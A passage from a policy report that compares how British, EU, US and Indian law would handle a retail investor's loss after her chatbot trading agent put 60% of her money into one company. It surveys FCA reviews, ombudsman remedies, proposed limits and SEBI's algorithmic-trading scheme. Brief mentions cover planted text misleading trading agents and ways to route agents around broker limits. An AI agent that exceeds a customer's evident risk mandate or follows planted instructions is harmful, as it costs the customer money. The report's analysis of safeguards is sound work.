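Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, value for money, customer understanding, and customer support.

The UK's Consumer Duty applies from the time a broker designs a service, whereas a US broker's duty of care over an investment begins when it recommends something. Before offering autonomous trading, Dana's broker must decide which customers it is for and check that they are likely to understand it. Afterwards, it must monitor the results and fix problems. If the broker's data showed that many agents were putting more than half of an account into one company, it would have to ask whether those customers had wanted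 that. An American broker that only provided the connection would not have to ask.

It is uncertain whether the Duty would have protected Dana. The Duty does not bring back the suitability test for ordinary share purchases, and a firm does not breach it merely because a customer loses money on a risk she understood and accepted. Dana surely knew that shares can fall, but it is much less clear that she had accepted the risk of an agent putting 60% of her money into one company after she asked for moderate risk.

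Interactive Brokers could mount a respectable defence by pointing to its ban on borrowing, its warning that agents may place orders customers did not intend, and its ten trial trades. But a warning is useful under the Duty only if customers understand it, and those who most need it may not. In a survey of 5,026 adults for Mills's review, 19% were confident about using AI and relatively unaware of its limitations, and another 7% lacked confidence but trusted its answers anyway. Mills warns that people who trust AI uncritically are more open to autonomous services and may be less alert to the risks.

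He thinks the Duty works well when AI recommends and a person decides. It becomes harder to apply when the customer only approves what the AI has prepared, and harder still when the AI acts within preset limits. Consent given once may not be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, and customers may lose money before they notice anything. The consumer group Which? told him in its evidence that the law expects consumers to take a certain amount of care, and that this standard may become obsolete if consumers no longer act for themselves.

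A regulator can also hold an individual responsible under the Senior Managers Regime, which requires a named executive to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the part of the business they run. Mills expects it to be harder for executives to show they took those steps when software acts on its own, though they remain accountable. Neither regime applies to the developer while it is unauthorised.

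### Could a chatbot offer targeted support?

Only about 9% of British adults get regulated financial advice in a year, and 61% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. Targeted support, which began in April 2026, is meant to help people like them. It lets a firm with the right FCA permission suggest an investment or pension decision to a group of customers who share certain characteristics. For example, a bank might suggest a diversified fund to customers with large cash savings and no expensive debts, without fully assessing each person.

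A general-purpose chatbot could not use this regime as it stands. Its developer would need permission and would have to design suggestions in advance for defined groups, whereas Dana's chatbot made up a portfolio for her on the spot. Permission to make suggestions also does not include permission to manage money. An authorised broker could use a language model to identify a customer's group and explain the suggestion for that group, if the broker could stop the model from generating other suggestions.

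Regulated firms complained to Mills that they cannot offer the personalised help that unregulated chatbots already give. Their complaint is reasonable. A broker that holds Dana's account and must look after her interests has to meet the full requirements for advice if it offers her more than a standard suggestion. The chatbot can discuss her own holdings without meeting those requirements. Mills suggests that the FCA might let firms use AI to give more personalised help once the technology makes fewer errors.

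### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* on 6 July 2026. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the regulator, consulted firms, consumer groups and technology companies before making seven recommendations, which the FCA's board may accept or reject.

Mills pays more attention to consumers' own agents than the SEC or FINRA has. He expects people increasingly to build agents and delegate parts of their finances to them, and cites Robinhood and Public as American examples. He is fairly hopeful about this because an agent that works for the customer could compare products across the market and filter out manipulative sales prompts, which a bank's own app may have little reason to do. But he expects people to hand over full control only in rare cases, though Robinhood already offers Americans something close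 to it, and he thinks full autonomy would fit poorly with British rules and public opinion.

He is mostly concerned about who falls outside the rules. He thinks the rules start to fit less well when a chatbot gives personalised recommendations, and may no longer match reality once it acts on its own. He recommends that within three to six months, or by 6 January 2027 at the latest, the FCA review how people use general-purpose chatbots for their finances and whether the existing definitions still work. He also wants a framework for agents that would give a customer's mandate a verifiable scope and limits and let her revoke it. If Dana had recorded a limit of 10% in any one company, such a mandate would show whether her agent had exceeded it.

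FCA chair Ashley Alder welcomed the report in general terms. He credited the regulator's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a more specific response in a speech on 19 October. The FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Rusu promised to work with industry and AI laboratories on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, but set no deadline. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that she also asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers".

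The request shows how little power the FCA has over companies it considers outside its remit. Better disclaimers would make people aware that they have no protection, but would not provide it.

On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' tests of AI. The examples add no new requirements, but EconoTimes notes that firms remain responsible for AI services that other companies supply. A British broker that put an outside developer's model in its own app would therefore find it hard to blame the developer.

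The FCA addressed AI agents directly on 24 November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. Dana's agent had no limit on how much it could invest in one company.

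In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do about it. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents the Mills Review as following that criticism, although Mills had started work in late 2025. The committee was mainly concerned with AI that financial firms use, so the guidance it requested might not have settled who is responsible for a customer's own chatbot.

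### What British investors believe

Many people who use chatbots for investing think they have protections they lack. On 24 July the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. According to Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*, 56% trusted AI tools for help with investing, compared with 47% for television and radio. 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 38% thought it acceptable to invest based on AI output alone. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help.

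These young people were already interested in investing, so the figures do not describe the public as a whole. The survey for Mills's review was nationally representative, but its results are only somewhat more reassuring. The FCA's *AI consumer research* reports that just 40% knew they would have no formal recourse if advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong.

Mills's researchers also asked adults whether they would let AI do more if such products were available. They found that 36% would probably or definitely use AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations, 30% would use AI that asked permission before each action, and 20% would use AI that acted alone within preset goals. People often don't use products they say they would, but 20% is far higher than the share of Robinhood's customers who have agentic accounts, which is under 1%.

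### Could Dana recover her money?

Dana could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can award more than £400,000. It decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and the firm must comply if the customer accepts the decision. Customers cannot sue over a breach of the Consumer Duty, but the ombudsman can take a breach into account. Dana would have a plausible complaint if the broker had promoted autonomous trading to beginners without checking that they understood it. On the present facts, she would probably lose, as in Ireland, because the broker carried out a valid order.

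The ombudsman could not consider her complaint about the developer, because it generally handles complaints only about authorised firms. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme would not help either. It generally pays up to £85,000 when an authorised firm has failed and cannot meet claims against it. Unlike SIPC in the United States, it can cover bad advice from the failed firm, but Dana's broker is solvent and gave her none. According to Katten, 32% of the young investors wrongly thought one of these bodies would cover them if AI advice went wrong.

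Dana could sue the developer in her local court, as she could in Ireland. British consumer law requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and does not let them exclude that duty. A cap on liability must be fair and cannot be lower than the price of the service. As under Irish law, these rules would help her mainly if the agent had misread a clear instruction.

Her most promising argument is untested and depends on the developer having needed authorisation. A company that makes an agreement while breaking the general prohibition cannot enforce that agreement against the customer. The customer can recover what they paid under it, plus compensation for losing the use of that money. From the developer, she would probably recover little more than her subscription.

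A companion rule could be worth much more, because it applies to the broker. If an authorised firm makes an agreement with a customer as a consequence of what an unauthorised company said or did in breach of the prohibition, the firm cannot enforce that agreement against her either. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Adams v Options* in 2021. An unauthorised firm had persuaded Mr Adams to move his pension to an authorised provider and invest in storage units. The court let him undo the arrangement at the provider's expense, even though the provider had given him no advice and its contract stated that it was only carrying out his instructions.

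Dana could argue that her chatbot did what the unauthorised firm did in that case. If she succeeded, she would return shares now worth $3,600 and recover the $6,000 she paid for them, so the broker would bear her whole $2,400 loss. She has no remedy as direct under American or EU law.

She would face serious obstacles. She would have to prove that the developer carried on a regulated activity in Britain, against the FCA's published view and despite the exclusions for overseas companies. Even if she proved this, a court may let the agreement stand if that is just and equitable, and it must consider whether the broker knew that the developer was breaking the law. A broker that had relied on the FCA's statement would have a strong argument. That argument would weaken if the FCA changed its view after reviewing general-purpose chatbots, and British brokers would then have good reason to care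 which chatbots their customers connect.

On the same facts, the three legal systems compare as follows:

| | United States | EU (Ireland) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need a licence? | Fairly strong argument that it is an adviser | Fairly strong argument in autonomous mode, weaker in approval mode | Arguable in both modes, but the FCA says general-purpose tools are outside its remit |
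| Must the broker check that the shares suit Dana? | Not unless it recommended them | No | No |
| What wider duty does the broker owe her? | Mainly supervision, order checks and best execution | To act honestly, fairly and in her best interests | To avoid foreseeable harm and support good outcomes |
| Cheapest route against the broker | FINRA arbitration, for a $75 filing fee | Free ombudsman | Free ombudsman, which can weigh the Consumer Duty |
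| Where can she claim against the developer? | Arbitration or small claims court for OpenAI; San Francisco for Anthropic | At home | At home |
| What if the developer lacked a licence it needed? | She may get her fees back | Irish law decides | She may get her fees back, and perhaps undo the purchase at the broker's expense |
| Who probably bears the $2,400? | Dana | Dana | Dana |

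## Which new rules have been proposed, and what would each change?

Under current law, Dana probably bears her own loss in all three legal systems. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has proposed a rule for AI agents that customers use themselves. Most proposals to change this come from members of Congress, researchers and campaigners, and some are still only questions. India has gone further, and its rules for retail customers' automated orders have applied to all its brokers since April 2026.

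| Option | Failure it addresses | Who would pay | Effect on Dana's $2,400 loss | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit at the broker | Too much money in one company | Broker, a little | Roughly halves it | Some customers want a concentrated bet |
| Approval by default | Orders the customer did not intend | Customer, in time | Prevents it if she spots the problem | People approve orders they do not understand |
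| Logs and dispute procedures | Mistakes that nobody can prove | Broker | At most changes who pays | They help only after the loss |
| Testing or certification | Errors a model makes often | Developer | Might prevent it | The next version may behave differently |
| Registration or fiduciary duty for developers | Nobody owes care over the choice | Developer, then subscribers | Might prevent it | Developers might withdraw the service |
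| Shared liability | Customers cannot recover losses | Developer and broker, then customers | Changes who pays, if her instruction was clear | Customers could gamble at others' expense |
| Existing law, with experiments | Rules written too early | Customers who lose money meanwhile | None | Harm comes before the remedy |

### Limits at the broker

In the June letter published by Rep. Foster's office, House Democrats asked whether the SEC had required or recommended approval procedures, logs, dispute processes, and limits on funding, positions and order size, but they did not propose specific limits. Several brokers already have some of these controls, so a rule requiring them should be fairly cheap to follow.

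A funding cap would reduce Dana's loss in proportion to her deposit. If she could have deposited only $1,000, the same 60% purchase would have cost her $240. But a cap that low would stop a customer from using a reliable agent for most of her savings. An order-size cap would protect her less, because the agent could split the purchase into smaller orders.

A position limit fits her case best. If the broker had barred the agent from putting more than 10% of the account into any one company, the chip maker would have cost her $400 instead of $2,400. The agent would probably have put the other $5,000 into similar companies, though, and if those had fallen 15%, she would have lost another $750, for a total of $1,150.

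The limit would need exceptions for diversified funds and could be awkward in small accounts. On Robinhood's average agentic balance of roughly $1,250, it would allow about $125 per company, which is less than the price of one share in many large firms. It would also frustrate a customer who wants to bet on one company. Making the limit a default that she can raise would mostly solve that problem. She would then have to decide how much to put in one company, which choosing "moderate" doesn't specify.

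Requiring approval by default would have shown Dana the order, but she might have approved it. Wang and Saxena recommend that the confirmation go through a channel the agent does not control, apply only to that exact order, and show the broker's calculation of the largest possible loss. For ordinary shares, that figure is the purchase price, so a warning that the order would put 60% of the account into one company would be more useful to her.

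The other recommendations are mainly for options. Brokers would limit agents to trades with a finite maximum loss and calculate that loss for each part of a trade as well as the whole, because one part may go through without the other. Selling uncovered options would need a separate approval that no agent could grant itself. This would not have helped Dana, but it is a strong proposal for options customers because it works even if nobody notices that planted text has misled the agent.

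Logs and a dispute procedure would help when an agent misreads an order, but they would not help Dana, because nobody disputes what she typed or what the agent bought.

Another concern is who sets the limits on agents. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare agents with earlier tools meant to serve users, such as ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the interface that Chrome extensions use, which substantially reduced what ad blockers could do without banning them. A broker could similarly give its own agent more freedom than outside ones and call the difference a safety measure. MCP now belongs to a foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers, with no formal place for users' organisations. An SEC rule would at least give the public a chance to comment.

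### India's scheme for automated retail orders

On 4 February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, issued a circular titled *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. It covers orders that software sends through a broker's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs connect to the broker's systems. The circular does not mention language models, but a chatbot that trades through a broker's API raises many of the same problems.

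SEBI's circular makes brokers responsible for the outside companies that supply trading algorithms. The broker is the principal and the supplier is its agent, and the broker is solely responsible for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading. SEBI does not regulate the suppliers directly, but the stock exchanges approve them, and brokers must also check them before accepting them. American brokers that disclaim responsibility for outside AI agents take nearly the opposite approach.

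A broker must also get the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, and for any change to it. SEBI calls an algorithm a "white box" if users can see and reproduce its logic, and a "black box" if they can't. The supplier of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes.

Customers who write their own programs face lighter rules. They need to register a program only if it sends more than ten orders per second on an exchange, according to Finsec Law, a legal guide to the scheme. They may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

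Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, which can use it to halt one faulty algorithm without stopping the others. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) says that all orders customers send through an API count as algorithmic, however slowly they arrive. Orders sent at a rate below the threshold carry a generic tag. Customers who run their own programs must also send orders from a fixed internet address. Matti's *Preparing to comply with SEBI's retail algo rules* told users of Zerodha's API that the broker would reject orders from unregistered addresses starting 1 April 2026.

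A fixed IP address costs about ₹500 to ₹1,000 a month (very roughly $5 to $12), according to Flattrade's *Understanding NSE's Guidelines for Client-Generated Algos*. That would matter little to an active trader, but over a year the higher price would use up about a tenth of the average balance in Robinhood's agentic accounts.

SEBI planned to start the scheme in August 2025 but postponed it to October, then gave brokers that were not ready a series of deadlines (SEBI, 2025). Brokers that missed them could not take on new retail customers for API trading from 5 January 2026. The full scheme has applied to every broker since 1 April.

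### Could an exchange register a language model?

Suppose Dana lives in Mumbai and connects her chatbot to an Indian broker. If the chatbot counts as a supplier's algorithm, it is clearly a black box, because nobody can reproduce its reasoning from a published set of rules. What the exchange would register is much less clear.

Registering the model alone would reveal little about how it trades, since the same model may buy index funds for one customer and shares in chip makers for another. Registering the model together with the customer's instruction would be more informative, but each new instruction would then count as a new algorithm and need its own research report. The developer would also have to register again whenever it changed the model. NSE also requires suppliers' strategies to run on the broker's servers, whereas ChatGPT and Claude run on servers their developers choose.

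Testing would also be difficult. SEBI expects exchanges to test all algorithms in simulation, but Wang's repeated runs show that one test result is a poor guide to the next. So a model that decides afresh each time can't sensibly be registered like a fixed program.

The scheme could still cover language models in other ways. A model could write a fixed program once, such as one that buys equal amounts of ten named shares every month, and the exchange could register that program. Or the exchange could approve limits on the model, such as what it may buy and how much it may put into one company, and let the model choose within them. Those limits would help Dana more than a research report would.

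Dana might instead count as a customer who runs her own algorithm. Her agent sends far fewer than ten orders per second, so it would need no registration. But SEBI describes these customers as "tech-savvy" people who use programming knowledge, and Dana only wrote one sentence in English. NSE also says these customers are responsible for any profit or loss, so she would bear the $2,400 loss herself.

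India's scheme would not have prevented Dana's loss under either classification. The threshold is based on how quickly orders are placed, and she lost the money on a single order. NSE's ban on algorithmic market orders, which execute at whatever price is available, protects customers from bad prices but does not prevent poor investment choices. If the chatbot counted as a supplier's algorithm, Dana would at least know whom to complain to, though the circular does not require the broker to compensate customers for poor investments.

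Indian brokers differ in how much access they give chatbots. Upstox offers a read-only connection. Zerodha's is also read-only, except that it allows orders that wait until a share reaches a chosen price. FYERS lets chatbots place orders "where enabled" and tells customers that they remain responsible for their decisions.

SEBI is also preparing guidelines on AI. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in November that they would come soon and would keep critical decisions under human supervision (IANS, *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets*, 2026). He was talking about firms that use AI, but if SEBI applied the same principle to customers' own agents, it could end autonomous mode in India.

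### Testing and certification

Wang and Saxena recommend that developers test agents against deliberate attacks before releasing them. They found no documentation of a full test of this kind for any of the 26 systems they examined. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of AI agents that use online platforms for their owners, goes further and proposes independent certification. The certifier would be liable for grossly negligent reviews, and suppliers of high-risk agents might first have to buy insurance or post a bond.

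Researchers are already building suitable tests. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) evaluates compliance controls for trading agents in simulation. One of its studies uses Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as the traders. Its code and results are public, so a broker or certifier could repeat the work.

A certificate could cover narrow behaviour, such as whether an agent keeps to a stated limit or asks for missing facts before it trades, but it could not guarantee good returns. Suppose a certifier gave a model Dana's instruction 300 times and the model never put more than a quarter of the money into one company. The certifier could then be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. Among 200,000 customers, a 1% failure rate would still mean 2,000 badly concentrated accounts. The result would also apply only to that version of the model and to instructions much like Dana's.

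Such a test would have prevented Dana's loss only if her model made this mistake often enough for the certifier to notice, and if the developer then fixed it. Developers would bear the cost first. Large ones could spread it over millions of subscribers, but a small developer might have to leave the market.

### Registration or a fiduciary duty for developers

The House members asked about registration and a best-interest duty for developers but took no position on either. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to adopt the "strongest possible fiduciary duty rule" for brokers and advisers. That rule would cover a chatbot's developer only if the developer counted as a broker or adviser.

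Congress could impose duties of care and loyalty on any company whose AI model can send orders to a user's brokerage account. A company whose chatbot only discusses shares would have no new duties. This limit would answer the objection that any rule on AI advice would cover too many ordinary conversations about money.

A duty of care would give the developer a reason to make the agent ask about Dana's finances and to stop it from putting 60% of her money in one company. This might have prevented the loss, though Ross and Lo's results suggest that asking more questions is not enough if the model ignores most of the answers. If the loss still happened, the SEC could order the developer to repay her. Dana's claim would remain weak unless Congress also let clients sue for damages, which the Advisers Act generally does not allow.

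Developers could respond by blocking trades altogether. Anthropic's consumer terms already forbid people to rely on Claude to buy securities, and a new duty would give the company a much stronger reason to enforce that ban. If trades were blocked, customers would lose a cheap and flexible service. Someone like Dana may not lose much, because a robo-adviser would sell her a diversified portfolio for a small fee. It would matter more to people who use agents for research or to carry out their own precise instructions.

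### Shared liability

*Delegation Rights* suggests making whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk responsible for it. The agent's supplier would be responsible for actions outside the user's authority, misleading claims and missing logs. The broker, as the platform, would be responsible for careless login checks, insecure connections, arbitrarily excluding certified agents, and using security as an excuse to favour its own. The paper presents this as a useful principle but acknowledges that its economic model does not imply a particular liability rule.

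The main argument for such a rule is that no single party has enough reason to invest in comprehensive security unless liability is clear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI agents that make payments and trades, makes this argument. The contracts Dana accepted leave both her broker and the developer with little to lose, so a shared-liability law would have to override those contracts to make much difference.

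Even then, Dana might recover nothing, because it is hard to prove that a 60% holding exceeded the authority she gave by asking for "moderate" risk. If she had written "no more than 10% in any one company", the agent would have exceeded her limit by $5,000, and the developer would owe her the $2,000 lost on that excess. The rule would reward customers for giving precise instructions, which also seem to produce better results.

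Customers would eventually pay for this protection through higher prices. If one account in a hundred lost $250 a year to errors that the rule covered, compensation would average only $2.50 per account. Deciding which losses qualified could easily cost more than that. Some customers would also take large risks, keep the gains, and blame the losses on misread instructions. Good logs would limit this problem but would not prevent disputes over words like "moderate".

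### Relying on existing law

Atkins and FINRA both prefer to apply existing rules to new technology, and Atkins favours letting it develop under no-action letters first. In January, FINRA asked its members for feedback on AI agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. India may try something similar. SEBI is exploring a sandbox where firms could test AI tools under controlled conditions while the regulator works out safeguards, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026).

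India's experience supports the case for waiting because it shows how quickly a detailed rule can become outdated. SEBI designed its scheme for programs with stable logic, but by the time the scheme applied to every broker, customers could connect chatbots, which lack stable logic.

Waiting would not have helped Dana, but it is easier to defend if regulators learn something from losses like hers. The SEC's staff could promise not to object to a new product if the broker limited deposits, set a default position limit, and reported its customers' losses and how concentrated their accounts became. But a company asks for an exemption only if it thinks a rule applies to it. Brokers already offer these accounts without an exemption, and most developers do not consider themselves advisers. The SEC may therefore have to say that some developers probably are advisers before any will volunteer for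 an experiment.

### Unofficial connections

Customers can often get around a broker's restrictions by connecting an agent another way. Zerodha's official connection mostly cannot place orders, but mtwn105's *zerodha mcp* offers an open-source one that can. In the United States, Wang and Saxena found that an unofficial connector for Schwab asks for human approval unless the user turns that step off with a documented command.

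Limits are harder to evade if they are part of the broker's own order system, because every connector has to go through it. India's scheme works this way, so an unofficial connector for Zerodha still has to use the customer's registered internet address, and its orders still count as algorithmic. Limits are weaker at American brokers that apply them only to dedicated agent accounts, since a customer could connect an unofficial agent to her ordinary account. An agent that clicks through the broker's website in her browser would be even harder to catch, including in India, because its orders look like her own.

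A duty on developers would be easier to avoid, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see or stop what it does. Of the 215 open-source options projects that Wang and Saxena found, 46 mentioned a family of open-weight models.

Evasion would probably be uncommon, at least at first. About three-quarters of those 215 projects had no stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. A customer who installs one of these projects has taken extra steps to avoid her broker's protections, whereas Dana used a connection that her broker advertised.
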